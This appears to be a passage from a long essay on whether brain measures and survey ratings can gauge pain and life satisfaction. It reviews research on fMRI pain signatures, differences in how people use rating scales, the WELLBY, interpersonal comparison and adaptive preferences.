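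Suppose that a region is active in 90% of scans of people in pain and 60% of scans of people having some other upsetting experience. If a hospital has equal numbers of both kinds of scan, only 60% of the scans in which the region is active come from people in pain. A pattern of activity can indicate pain more reliably. With a fixed cut-off, the signature flagged 85% of the painful conditions in the break-up study and 27% of the conditions in which people looked at a former partner, so 76% of the conditions it flagged were painful.

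The researchers have shown that advantage only against the alternatives they tried. The signature also responded more to strong harmless warmth than to mild warmth, so it partly reflects how intense a bodily sensation is.

The brain pattern that researchers find also depends on which sign of pain they train the model to predict. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* found that existing brain signatures of pain could not predict how much people's faces showed it. The researchers then fitted a new pattern to facial expressions, and it had little or no overlap with the existing signatures. Using a brain signature to settle a disagreement between a patient's face and words would therefore require first choosing between one trained on faces and one trained on words.

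### Comparing one person with another

The nurse in the walk-in clinic has to decide which of two patients is in more pain. The first of the 2013 experiments could not test whether a scan would help with that decision, because the researchers had chosen each person's temperatures to produce similar pain ratings across people.

Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity*, applied the same 48°C heat to 101 healthy adolescents and adults. Their average ratings ranged from 0.07 to 10 on a ten-point scale. The researchers found no part of the brain that was more active in people who reported more pain. The 2013 signature appeared in all 101 people, but its strength had a correlation of only .002 with their ratings. A new model trained on this same group did only slightly better, with a correlation of .13, and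 its predictions were off by about seven points.

The equipment was sensitive enough to detect differences both within and between people. Within the same person, the signature responded more strongly to 48°C than to 47°C. When the researchers played everyone a loud tone, people who rated it as more intense had more activity in the brain's hearing areas. Brain activity failed to reflect differences between people's ratings only for pain, whether from heat or cold.

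A measure can easily track changes in each person's pain without showing who is in more pain. Suppose Anna's brain signal rises from 2 to 3 as her pain goes from 6 to 7, while Ben's rises from 4 to 5 as his pain goes from 1 to 2. Ben has the higher signal but much less pain. A doctor could use the signal to check whether a drug is helping Anna, but a nurse could not use it to decide whether Anna or Ben should be seen first, and Edgeworth could not have used it to maximise pleasure over a population.

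Hoeppli and colleagues think the differences in people's ratings mostly reflected real differences in pain. People who gave high ratings were no more anxious or depressed than the rest, and no more inclined to dwell on pain. People who gave low ratings also needed a larger rise from 43°C before they reliably reported more pain, whereas someone who just preferred low numbers should notice a small rise as easily as anyone. If Hoeppli and colleagues are wrong, and people felt much the same pain but used the scale differently, the scans would be right and the ratings misleading.

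This is decent evidence, but it isn't independent of the ratings. The researchers used people's ratings to work out what they could tell apart, so someone who crowds every answer into the bottom of the scale may seem to miss differences that he felt. The most sensitive people needed a larger drop from 49°C before they reported less unpleasantness, which could mean that their ratings were already near the top of the scale.

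### Chronic pain and implanted electrodes

A few seconds of heat on the arm is a poor model of chronic pain. *A Deep Brain Stimulation Trial Period for Treating Chronic Pain* cites fMRI evidence that chronic pain and brief pain from a stimulus have patterns of brain activity that don't overlap. A measure based on one kind of pain may therefore miss the other.

Researchers have studied chronic pain directly by recording from electrodes inside patients' brains. Popular Science's *Doctors recorded brainwaves to finally 'see' their patients' chronic pain* describes the first long-term study, published in 2023. For three to six months, patients answered questions about their pain and then pressed a remote control that made the implant save a sample of brain activity. Using each patient's own recordings, the researchers trained a computer model that could predict that patient's pain scores. Recordings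 from the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes, were the most useful for these predictions.

In *Decoding Chronic Pain States from Distributed Intracranial Recordings*, Saal, Khambhati and colleagues recorded activity for several days at dozens of places in the brains of six patients whose nerve pain had resisted treatment. They trained a model for each patient to tell high pain from low pain, and the models did better than chance in five of the six. The typical accuracy score was .72, which means that, given one random moment of high pain and one of low pain, a model would rank them correctly 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The useful signals were spread widely through the brain and differed a great deal from patient to patient.

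These measures are already good enough to help with treatment. In a trial reported in 2025, *Personalized, closed-loop deep brain stimulation for chronic pain*, doctors first spent ten days in hospital with patients, finding where stimulation relieved pain in each of the six. Five got meaningful relief and received permanent implants, which recorded brain activity and adjusted the stimulation when a patient's personal pain signal changed. This worked better than sham stimulation, and for some the benefit lasted up to three and a half years.

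This is probably the closest anyone has come to a working hedonimeter, although it measures pain instead of pleasure. It doesn't provide a common scale, because each model is trained on one patient's ratings. If two patients mean different things by a seven, a seven from their implants will also represent different levels of pain.

### Pleasure, displeasure and wanting

The evidence is much thinner for pleasant feelings. Lindquist, Satpute and colleagues (2016), in *The Brain Basis of Positive and Negative Affect*, pooled 397 brain-imaging studies with 6,827 participants to examine how the brain distinguishes pleasant from unpleasant feelings. They found little support for the idea that a single system becomes more active as feelings improve and less active as they worsen, or for the idea that pleasure and displeasure each have their own system. Mostly the same regions, including the amygdala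 and the front of the insula, became active in both pleasant and unpleasant conditions, and no region responded only to one. The left amygdala and insula tended to respond more to unpleasant conditions, and activity in one area low in the front of the brain partly fit the single-system idea.

The researchers also trained a program to judge from a study's map of brain activity whether the study had induced pleasant or unpleasant feelings. The program was right 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

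The pooled studies show that nobody can read pleasure from the rough location of brain activity, but a hedonimeter that used a finer measure might still succeed. The studies' maps contained only the published locations of peak activity, each expanded into a sphere, so they lacked the fine detail that the pain signature depends on. Lindquist and colleagues cite recordings from monkeys in which some cells in the amygdala respond more to juice and others to an unpleasant puff of air. A coarse map would blur those cells together. The pooled studies also leave open whether dissatisfaction is just the low end of satisfaction, partly because the original studies seldom reported decreases in activity.

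A brain measure could also pick up how much someone wants a thing rather than how much they like it. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, separate liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the pull it exerts. Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, much as newborn babies do, and these reactions let researchers study liking apart from the effort an animal makes to get food. Drugs that block dopamine, a chemical messenger often described as the source of pleasure, make rats seek food less. But rats given these drugs still lick their lips at sugar, and so do rats whose dopamine pathway has been destroyed.

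Liking depends on a few "hotspots" in the brain, each about a cubic millimetre in a rat. Stimulating one of them with an opioid at least doubles the rat's pleased reactions to sugar. Stimulating the same spot with dopamine makes the rat want to eat more without making it like the taste better. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the circuits for liking are small and fragile while those for wanting are large and robust, which may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

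A decision system that treated dopamine activity as a sign of pleasure would therefore count craving as satisfaction.

The experiments that separate liking from wanting have a weakness, because they rely on rats' facial reactions as evidence of what the rats like. Berridge and Kringelbach also hold that liking reactions can occur without conscious pleasure. If so, a hotspot could be active in someone who feels nothing, and its activity would not measure felt satisfaction.

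The best candidate for a sign of pleasure in the human brain is activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex. After people eat a lot of one food, they enjoy its taste less, and this area responds less to that food but not to another they haven't eaten. The taste itself hasn't changed, so the activity seems to track the pleasure. But it may not cause the pleasure. In the 1950s, surgeons removed or disconnected most of the prefrontal lobe in thousands of patients, who kept most of their capacity for enjoyment as far as anyone could tell. A decision system that used orbitofrontal activity to measure pleasure might have classified these patients as feeling none.

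### Whether a brain measure can correct the reports it came from

Nearly all of the human measures began with people's ratings. Critics object that a model trained on ratings must inherit their faults, but whether it does depends on the fault. If people are as likely to report too much as too little, as Edgeworth assumed, their errors mostly cancel and the model may be more accurate than a single report. If the whole training group tends to understate pain, the errors will not cancel, just as the less expressive town's did not. If only ashamed people understate their pain, the model might learn to treat the brain activity that accompanies shame as a sign of comfort.

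The objection is weaker when the people in the training group have no reason to hide what they feel. A model trained on candid volunteers could in principle detect pain in a man who denies it or a patient who can't respond, if that person's brain processes pain as the volunteers' brains do. Wager and colleagues warn that their brain signature of pain could not rule out pain with an unusual basis in the brain, the same problem that Lewis's madman posed for definitions of pain.

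Defenders of brain measures can also point to the history of the thermometer. People first had to judge thermometers by their own sensations, checking that the liquid rose in things that felt hotter. Later they trusted thermometers over their sensations. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has just been in iced water and cool to one that has just been in hot water, but different thermometers give the same reading, and it is easy to explain why the hands went wrong. Researchers might likewise begin by checking a brain measure against people's reports of satisfaction and later use it to correct those reports.

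The comparison with a thermometer is limited because the thermometer showed that people were wrong about the water's temperature, but they were right that it felt warm to one hand. Using a brain measure to correct reports of pain would mean correcting people about the feeling itself, and a sincere report of a strong present feeling is already very good evidence. Reports are more open to correction when people remember a feeling, choose a number for it or have a motive to misreport it. Berridge and Kringelbach note that two people may rate the same stimulus differently because one of them has been through childbirth or a severe injury, and they argue that ratings are not always more accurate than bodily and neural reactions.

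For pain, this kind of correction has barely begun. The closest example is a study by Hoeppli and colleagues, who touched 73 people with stimuli at 0.5°C and 3°C. Pain ratings did not differ reliably between the two temperatures, but brain scans did. The scans may have detected a difference in pain that the ratings missed, or they may have detected a difference in nociception, the nervous system's processing of harmful stimuli, which can vary without any change in how much something hurts. Hoeppli and colleagues suspect that brain activity reflects nociception more than it reflects differences in pain between people.

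But the 2013 signature predicted people's pain ratings even after the researchers allowed for temperature, so it measures more than the stimulus. It still doesn't cover everything that makes pain better or worse. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* reports that the effects of heat and of people's own efforts to control their pain run through different brain systems. Researchers have also built a second signature to predict the part of people's ratings that neither the stimulus nor the first signature could explain. When the first signature and the ratings disagreed, they took the ratings to contain something real and added to the brain measure. By contrast, when thermometers disagreed with how hot things felt, people trusted the thermometers. Hoeppli and colleagues conclude that the old clinical rule that "pain is what the patient says it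 is" still stands.

Research on satisfaction is less advanced. None of these studies offers a tested pattern of brain activity for contentment that could justify overruling someone who says she is content. On life satisfaction, Berridge and Kringelbach mention studies in which people who rated their wellbeing higher had more activity in the left prefrontal cortex than in the right, but other studies of positive feeling found no such difference.

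Better scanners would remove only part of the difficulty, because a momentary feeling is different from a judgement of one's life. The retired teacher was content at eight in the evening and still gave her life five out of ten. A perfect hedonimeter would have recorded her contentment, but an official who wanted her opinion of her life would still have had to ask her.

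## How people differ in what they mean by satisfied

Suppose the interviewer who rang the retired teacher also rings two of her neighbours, Marta and Owen, and both rate their lives 7 out of 10. Marta avoids high numbers and gives even the films she loves an 8, so she may still be much more satisfied than Owen. In that case, the difference in how they use the scale cancels out the difference in how they feel.

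Two people may also be equally satisfied but judge their lives by different standards. Marta has money, good health and a close family, but she compares her life with the musical career she nearly had. Owen has lost two jobs, but he compares his life with his father's, which was harder.

A decision system should detect differences in how people feel and correct for differences in how they use the rating scale. Differences in standards are harder to handle. Nobody can judge a life without some standard, so Owen's modest one is part of why he really is satisfied. But if the system is meant to measure how well his life is going, his answer could be misleading, especially if hardship has lowered his standard.

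### When averages can be compared

Write *s* for a person's inner level of satisfaction and *r* for the answer they give. The rule that turns one into the other is the person's reporting function, *f*:

*r* = *f*(*s*).

Feelings have no logical upper limit but the scale stops at 10, so everyone has to find some way to convert a feeling into a number. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, answers are fully comparable only if each person's conversion is linear, so that every one-point step represents the same change in feeling, and everyone uses the same conversion, so that a 7 means the same thing for all people at all times.

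If both conditions hold, everyone's answer is *r* = *a* + *b* × *s*, with the same *a* and the same positive *b*. The average answer in any group is then *a* + *b* × (the group's average *s*), so the group with the higher average answer is also more satisfied on average.

Comparing averages can still work when people differ in some ways. Suppose everyone has the same *b* but a different *a*, because some people, like Marta, mark everything low. A comparison of two towns still comes out right if the average *a* is the same in both, as it is when each has a similar share of people who mark low. If politeness lowers every answer by a point in one town but not in the other, the comparison fails, as it did for the town whose people seldom frowned.

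When the same person answers twice, *a* cancels out, because the change in the answer is *b* × (the change in *s*). This is a good reason to follow people over time, but it works only if their reporting functions stay the same. *Shifts in subjective well being scales* describes someone who rates herself 8 out of 10, then has an experience that shows her how much better life can be and now thinks of herself as an 8 out of 50. On the original 10-point scale she would have to answer 1 or 2, although nothing in her life has become worse.

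### Stretching the scale

In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) challenged the assumption that the steps between answers on a happiness scale are equal. Many surveys ask people only whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. These answers put people in order but don't show how far apart they are, and Bond and Lang argued that order is almost never enough to establish which of two groups is happier on average.

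For example, group A might have two people at level 4, and group B one person at level 1 and one at level 6. Squaring every level keeps all four people in the same order.

| Group | Levels | Average | Levels squared | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 | 16 |
| B | 1 and 6 | 3.5 | 1 and 36 | 18.5 |

Group A is ahead in the first version and group B in the second. If people report the square root of what they feel, so that *r* = √*s*, their answers will match the levels in the first version and their true levels will match those in the second. Someone who knows only the order of the answers can't tell which version is right.

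Stretching the scale cannot reverse a ranking if one group is ahead at every step. Here, everyone in A is at 2 or above, compared with only half of B, but half of B is at 5 or above, compared with nobody in A. Which group ranks higher therefore depends on how much the upper steps are worth relative to the lower ones.

Statisticians often add an assumption to get round this, such as that satisfaction in each group follows a bell curve. Bond and Lang showed that this doesn't help unless both groups have exactly the same spread. If a group's levels follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², replacing each level *s* with *e*^(*cs*) gives the group an average of

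*e*^(*cμ* + *c*²*σ*²/2).

As *c* grows, the variance matters more relative to the mean. If one group has mean 5 and variance 1, and another has mean 4 and variance 4, the second overtakes the first once *c* exceeds 2/3. If the first group had the larger variance, stretching the bottom of the scale could reverse the ranking instead.

*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results* applies the argument to nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness, comparisons between countries, and the claim that people are least happy in middle age. None of the nine follows from the data without an assumption about how happiness is distributed.

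A ministry could avoid the problem by comparing medians, since stretching the scale doesn't change which person is in the middle. But the median would not move if everyone in the bottom third became much more miserable, and those are often the people the ministry most wants to help.

### How much people stretch the scale

Bond and Lang treat every stretch of the scale that preserves order as possible. In the bell-curve example, *c* = 2/3 means that about half of the distance from 0 to 10 lies between 9 and 10. It is hard to believe that many people use a scale that way, and two lines of research suggest they don't.

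*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) compares people's answers about satisfaction with what they do next. It uses yearly surveys of tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia, some of whom took part for decades. The surveys asked how satisfied people were with their home, partner, job or health. Kaiser and Oswald then checked whether each person moved house, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital within the following year. In nine of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction number predicted these events better than a whole set of facts such as income, education and marital status. Some margins were tiny. For moving house in Germany, the model with the satisfaction number explained 9.1% of the variation, and the model with the social and economic facts explained 8.9%.

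The shape of the relationship matters more for Bond and Lang's argument. As reported satisfaction rose, the chance of leaving fell in a nearly straight line. This doesn't prove that reporting functions are straight. If the chance of leaving is *g*(*s*), where *s* is actual satisfaction, and people report *r* = *f*(*s*), then plotting that chance against *r* gives *g*(*f*⁻¹(*r*)), which is a straight line whenever *f* and *g* bend in the same way. But the lines were nearly straight for several kinds of decision in three countries, and it would be a considerable coincidence if the two bends matched every time.

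The result is weaker evidence about comparisons between people. The main analyses tested whether someone was more likely to leave in a year when they were less satisfied than usual, so the findings would have been the same if Marta's 7 meant the same as Owen's 9. Kaiser also said in INET Oxford's *Feelings ratings are highly predictive of future behaviour* that nobody yet knew whether the pattern holds in poorer countries or differs between groups such as men and women.

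The other approach is to ask people how they space the numbers. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, gave 1,127 people in the United States and Britain an ordinary life satisfaction question, then a line with a movable marker for each answer from 0 to 10. Participants placed the markers to show how far apart the answers had seemed to them. The researchers scored how uneven each person's spacing was by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by the largest standard deviation possible. Equal gaps score 0, and one gap that takes up the whole line scores 1.

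The average score was 0.17 among people who passed checks on attention and understanding. About 36% said they meant the gaps to be equal, and few scored above 0.5. Other methods gave averages between 0.12 and 0.24. In one, people rated their height from 0 to 10 and then gave it in ordinary units, which showed how many centimetres each step covered.

Squaring the levels on a scale from 0 to 10, as in the example of groups A and B, makes the gaps 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, which gives a score of 0.19. People report scores close to this, so the reversal between the two groups is a realistic worry. The stretch in the bell-curve example scores about 0.5, which is higher than almost anyone reports.

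Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated about 28,500 estimates from 73 economics papers. Some stretch could reverse the direction of 60% of the estimates, but plausible stretches, those with a score of up to about 0.2, could reverse only 25%. Most of the estimates were for background variables that the papers hardly discussed. Plausible stretches reversed almost none of the statistically significant main findings.

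People seldom think about the spacing of a scale until someone asks, so in the marker task they may have chosen equal gaps because they looked tidy. The height ratings avoid this problem and gave similar results, though people may use numbers differently when rating their height and their lives. The evidence supports trusting most findings about what makes people more or less satisfied, but the sizes of the effects are much less certain. Across the studies that measured both, unemployment lowered satisfaction by two to five times as much as one unit of log income raised it, depending on which plausible stretching of the scale the researchers applied.

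### Correcting for how people use numbers

Kaiser and Lepinteur's test covers uneven steps, but not people who mark everything low or use only part of the scale. Barrington-Leigh (2024) studied people who give only a few prominent answers, such as 0, 5 and 10. Someone who would otherwise have said 8 may say 10. Education, and to a lesser extent income, predicts who answers this way. Barrington-Leigh argues that this habit helps explain why education often seems to add little or nothing to life satisfaction once researchers allow for income.

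Researchers can detect such habits by having everyone rate the same thing. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. Suppose a vignette describes Jan, who has a steady job and good health but often quarrels with his wife. Marta rates Jan's life 5 and Owen rates it 7. Since both are rating the same life, King and colleagues take the difference to show that they use the scale differently. The simplest correction records only whether people rate themselves below, level with or above Jan. Marta and Owen both rate their own lives 7, which puts Marta above Jan and Owen level with him.

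Correcting for differences in how people use the scale can change important results. Angelini, Cavapozzi and colleagues (2014), in *Do Danes and Italians rate life satisfaction in the same way*, used vignettes with older people in ten European countries and found that these differences explained much of the gap in reported life satisfaction. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* notes that Denmark fell from first place to fifth after the correction. It also cites work in which the correction removed a difference between Dutch and American people in how much income affects life satisfaction.

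Vignettes work only if everyone imagines the same Jan and rates him by the rule they use for themselves. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* tested both assumptions on health vignettes with more than 52,000 people in ten countries. People mostly rated the characters by the rule they used for themselves, but different countries and social groups understood the same vignette differently. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior*, a study of older adults in eight African and Asian countries, found that both assumptions failed in comparisons between countries. Vignettes about a whole life probably do no better, because they leave more for the reader to fill in. A reader whose own marriage is unhappy may picture much worse quarrels than Jan's vignette describes.

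Vignettes also can't show whether people use the scale differently or hold different standards. Owen might rate Jan's life 7 because he is generous with numbers, or because he thinks a man with a steady job and good health is doing very well. The correction removes an error in the first case, but in the second it removes part of Owen's satisfaction, since he would judge his own life by the same standard. If Danes are content with ordinary lives that Italians would find disappointing, then the original ranking, with Denmark first, was correct about life satisfaction, and the corrected one is closer to a ranking of circumstances.

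In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate things such as the darkness of a circle, rather than imaginary lives, for some of their questions. People answered these "calibration questions" on the same 0 to 100 slider they used for questions about their own lives. Across 3,358 online workers, each person's ratings were close to a linear function of everyone else's. Two numbers were therefore enough to describe how a person used the scale: a shifter, for how high or low they marked everything, and a stretcher, for how much of the scale they used.

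Suppose that the average person rates three circles 20, 50 and 80, while Marta rates them 35, 50 and 65. Her rule is

Marta's rating = 25 + 0.5 × (the average person's rating).

If she then rates her life satisfaction 65, the average person who felt the same would have said (65 − 25) / 0.5 = 80. In practice, a handful of circles gives too noisy an estimate to correct one person's answer, so Benjamin and colleagues correct only group statistics, such as averages and spreads.

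The correction hardly changed how life satisfaction related to characteristics such as age and income, but it did change several results for anxiety. People differed less in how they used the scale around the typical answer for life satisfaction than around the one for anxiety. The largest effect was on inequality, as allowing for scale use and random error removed more than half of the apparent variation in wellbeing between people. A ministry using the raw answers would therefore greatly overestimate inequality in wellbeing. As a check, the researchers applied their method to people's ratings of their own height, and the corrected ratings matched their height in ordinary units more closely.

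About three fifths of the differences in scale use were common to all kinds of question. Asking people to rate how dark circles look can't reveal the rest, such as a reluctance to give high marks that applies only when people rate their own lives. Kaiser praised the method in The Unjournal's evaluation of *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* but wanted more diverse and reliable samples. Unlike vignettes, circles don't remove differences in people's standards, because people's hopes for life don't affect how dark a circle looks. Circles therefore suit a system meant to measure satisfaction itself.

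### How much satisfaction people want

Surveys usually treat the highest satisfaction score as the best answer for everyone. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (Krys, Kostoula and colleagues, 2024) draws on a study that asked about 13,000 people in 49 countries how strongly an ideal or perfect person would agree with statements expressing satisfaction with life. Only about 15% chose the maximum. Nearly everyone thought the ideal person would be at least a little satisfied, but about a quarter were below the top of the scale themselves and did not want to be more satisfied.

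Ideal levels of satisfaction were higher in countries that were more Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD). The correlation was .56 when the researchers combined this study with an earlier one, and .51 after they controlled for each country's actual satisfaction. Latin Americans were about as satisfied as one would expect of people in the top-ranked countries, but their ideals were lower than those of northwestern Europeans. Krys and colleagues connect such differences to traditions that value other things more than satisfaction. In Japan, for instance, people may worry that their own happiness will trouble others.

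Part of this pattern could come from how people use the scale, because people in some countries avoid extreme answers and would also avoid them when describing an ideal person. Adjusting for actual satisfaction should remove some of that effect, since the same reluctance lowers both answers. The question also asked about an ideal person, and how much contentment someone admires might differ from how much they want. Even so, an 8 probably means something different to a person who wants an 8 than to a person who wants a 10. A system that tried to move both of them to 10 would give the first person something she doesn't want.

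The wording of the question also affects what people judge. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by people's answers to the Cantril Ladder, a question in which they imagine a ladder with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst at the bottom, and say which step they are on. Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024), in *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, gave 1,581 British adults either this question or one of four variations, and asked them to describe what the top of the scale meant.

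With the original ladder question, 17.3% of the words concerned power or money. The figure fell to about 11% without the ladder, and to about 7% when the words "top" and "bottom" were also removed. It was about 5% when the top stood for the most harmonious life. People also preferred a lower position on the original ladder, averaging 8.4 compared with 8.9 without the ladder, and fewer than a third wanted to be at the very top.

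That last result is odd if taken literally, because the top of the ladder was the best possible life for the person answering, and it is hard to see what anyone could prefer to that. Many participants probably pictured a rich and powerful life and didn't want quite that much of either. Most of the words had nothing to do with power or money, and all the participants were British, so the result doesn't show that the ladder measures wealth. But if people in one country think of riches and people in another think of family, they are making different judgements, and correcting for how they use the scale can't make those judgements the same.

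### Whether one person's satisfaction can be compared with another's

All of these methods assume there is a fact about whether Marta is more satisfied than Owen. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), the economist Lionel Robbins denied that anyone could establish such a fact scientifically. Economists had argued that moving a pound from a rich man to a poor one increases total satisfaction, because each extra pound matters less to someone who already has many. Robbins accepted that we can observe what each man chooses when prices and incomes change, but he argued that no choice by either man shows whose satisfaction is greater, and that neither can look into the other's mind.

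Robbins did not think people should stop comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. In a later comment he said he was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but he regarded this as an ethical rule. He told the story of a Brahmin who claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he could not think of an observation that would prove him wrong.

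John Harsanyi, another economist, replied in 1955 that we compare people's satisfaction the same way we learn that they have feelings at all. I can't observe your pain, but when you hit your thumb and shout, I infer it by assuming that you are built much as I am. Harsanyi argued that if two people behave alike in every observable respect, it is bad scientific practice to suppose a hidden difference between them. On his view, comparing Marta with Owen means imagining being each of them, with their tastes and upbringing as well as their circumstances. Once we have allowed for every known difference, we should assume that they would react alike.

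This is a strong answer to the Brahmin, who gave no evidence of a difference. Anyone who rejected it because hidden differences are always possible would also have to doubt that other people feel anything. The answer resembles Putnam's argument that we should accept the explanation that fits everything we know and needs no special assumptions. Even researchers who use calibration questions rely on a modest version of it, since they assume that a circle looks equally dark to everyone.

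Harsanyi's answer helps less in deciding between Marta and Owen. People can differ a great deal even after we allow for what we know about them, as Hoeppli's volunteers apparently did when they rated the same heat, so assuming that any two people are alike would often be a mistake. Unless there is evidence against it, it is more reasonable to assume that unknown differences are about equally common in two large groups, and comparing the groups' averages requires only that assumption.

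It may also be easier to compare people's feelings than their judgements of their whole lives. Severe pain takes over anyone's attention, so an observer has something similar to compare in two people. But Marta and Owen each measure their lives against their own ideal, and nothing obvious makes a step towards hers equal to a step towards his.

A decision system can't avoid the problem by refusing to compare people. A nurse who sends patients in by order of arrival still makes one of them wait longer, and if she has any evidence that that patient is in more pain, ignoring it makes the decision worse.

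### The WELLBY

Some governments and charities now compare satisfaction by counting wellbeing-adjusted life years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. A programme that raises 200 people's answers by half a point for three years produces 200 × 0.5 × 3 = 300 WELLBYs. The UK Treasury's 2021 guidance on wellbeing values each one at £13,000 in 2019 prices, so that officials can compare a programme's benefits with its cost.

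The measure works only if reporting functions are linear. Suppose a ministry can pay for therapy that moves 500 people from 2 to 3 for a year, or for a park that moves 400 people from 7 to 8. The therapy produces 500 WELLBYs and the park 400. But if people report the square root of what they feel, the step from 2 to 3 represents 9 − 4 = 5 units of feeling and the step from 7 to 8 represents 64 − 49 = 15. The therapy then produces 2,500 units and the park 6,000. If the reporting function curved the other way, the therapy would be much further ahead. The ministry can't dismiss the square-root rule, because it is about as uneven as the average person's scale in Kaiser and Lepinteur's survey.

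Estimates of how much money would offset a loss of satisfaction depend on the same assumption. Using data on 1.2 million Americans, Kaiser and Lepinteur calculated how much extra income would make up for the satisfaction a typical person loses through unemployment. They got about $226,000 a year when they treated the steps on the satisfaction scale as equal, and between $186,000 and $312,000 when they allowed plausible uneven steps.

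Comparing WELLBYs between people also requires them to use a similar range of the scale. A WELLBY counts a change, so it isn't affected if Marta marks everything low. But if she uses only half of the scale and Owen uses all of it, the same large improvement in their lives would move her answer half as far as his. Such differences should balance out between two random halves of a town's residents, so a trial that gives therapy to one half can still measure the effect fairly. They may not balance out when a charity compares therapy in Kenya with therapy in Denmark.

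Randomising doesn't solve the problem when a programme changes people's reporting functions. Therapy might teach someone to notice how good an ordinary day is, which is a real gain, or it might only make her more willing to give high marks. Asking her to rate the same circles before and after therapy would help tell these apart, but it would only detect changes in habits that affect all her ratings.

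Counting WELLBYs also means treating life satisfaction as wellbeing, or at least as a good sign of it, and leaving out babies and dogs. It means valuing a point the same wherever on the scale it falls and whoever gains it, which is a choice of aggregation rule. If a programme saves lives, someone also has to decide which score marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Ten extra years at 6 add 60 WELLBYs if that score is 0, but only 10 if it is 5.

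A ministry can reduce the risk from some of these assumptions by recalculating its totals with several plausible spacings between the points on the scale. If the therapy ranks above the park every time, uneven spacing is no reason to doubt the ranking. If the order changes, the ministry needs better evidence about how much the improvement matters to each group. It could start by asking people who have rated their satisfaction at 2 at one time and 7 at another.

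## Contentment among people who live in hardship

Owen, who rates his life 7 out of 10 despite having lost two jobs, may be satisfied partly because he has stopped expecting steady work. That would be an adaptive preference, which is a preference or standard that has shrunk to fit what a person can get. Philosophers and economists disagree about how much a decision system should rely on satisfaction that depends on adaptive preferences.

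### Sen's argument

In *The Standard of Living* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen imagines a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content with his life. Sen can't believe that this man is doing well just because he is satisfied. He makes a similar point about desire fulfilment. A battered slave or a "hopeless destitute" may want very little and get it, but Sen doesn't see this as the same kind of success as when better-placed people get what they confidently demand. He thinks that comparing people's desires would be misleading, though unlike Robbins he doesn't doubt that such comparisons are possible.

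The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Some people who lack health, safety or enough to eat are sincerely satisfied.
2. They are satisfied because they have learned to want or expect no more than they can get.
3. Satisfaction that comes about in this way does not show that a person is well off.
4. So a decision system that judges how well off people are by their satisfaction will overrate these people's lives, and may give them too little help.

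The third step is the disputed one. A hedonist can reply that if felt satisfaction is good for people, it is good for the contented labourer too, however he came by it. The labourer's smile and survey answer accurately reflect his satisfaction, so the dispute is about the value claim, not the evidence claim.

Sen mostly answers the hedonist by appealing to the reader's reaction to the case. His argument about desire is better. People may stop desiring something because they have lost hope or fear disappointment, while still valuing it. Someone can consistently say that he values a thing, lacks it and has learned to be happy without it. His own values are then a reason not to treat his contentment as a complete measure of his wellbeing, and no outsider has to supply a standard. But this argument doesn't apply to people who no longer value what they lack.

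The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes two real cases from India in *Women and Human Development*. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage because she thought abuse was part of a woman's lot. Jayamma never protested when the brick kiln where she worked paid women less than men, even though the women did heavier work. Neither woman was clearly content. The abuse hurt Vasanti, so a measure of felt satisfaction could have detected it. Jayamma saw no point in getting upset about something she couldn't change, which is closer to resignation.

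Nussbaum's best example comes from a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, where she met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they washed more often, kept flies off their food and pressed the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Their discontent had gone "way up", so a system using James's test of outcry and appeasement might have rated the programme a failure. But the women were happy with the changes and would not have chosen to go back. Nussbaum's account of their earlier feelings seems to rest on what people told her later, so it is weaker evidence than interviews from both periods.

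Sen (2002), in *Health*, found a similar pattern in reports of illness. People in the Indian state of Kerala had a life expectancy of about 74 years, the highest in the country, but also reported the most illness. People in Bihar had short lives and poor medical care, but the lowest rate of reported illness. Americans reported even more illness than Keralans. Sen's explanation is that people with schooling and access to doctors can better recognise a treatable condition, whereas others take it for a natural state.

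Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) challenged this explanation in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* They tested it on Indian survey data and found that self-rated ill health varied with social and economic position as one would expect if the reports were valid. Both findings could be true, since poorer people might report more illness than their richer neighbours even if everyone in Bihar reported less than people in Kerala.

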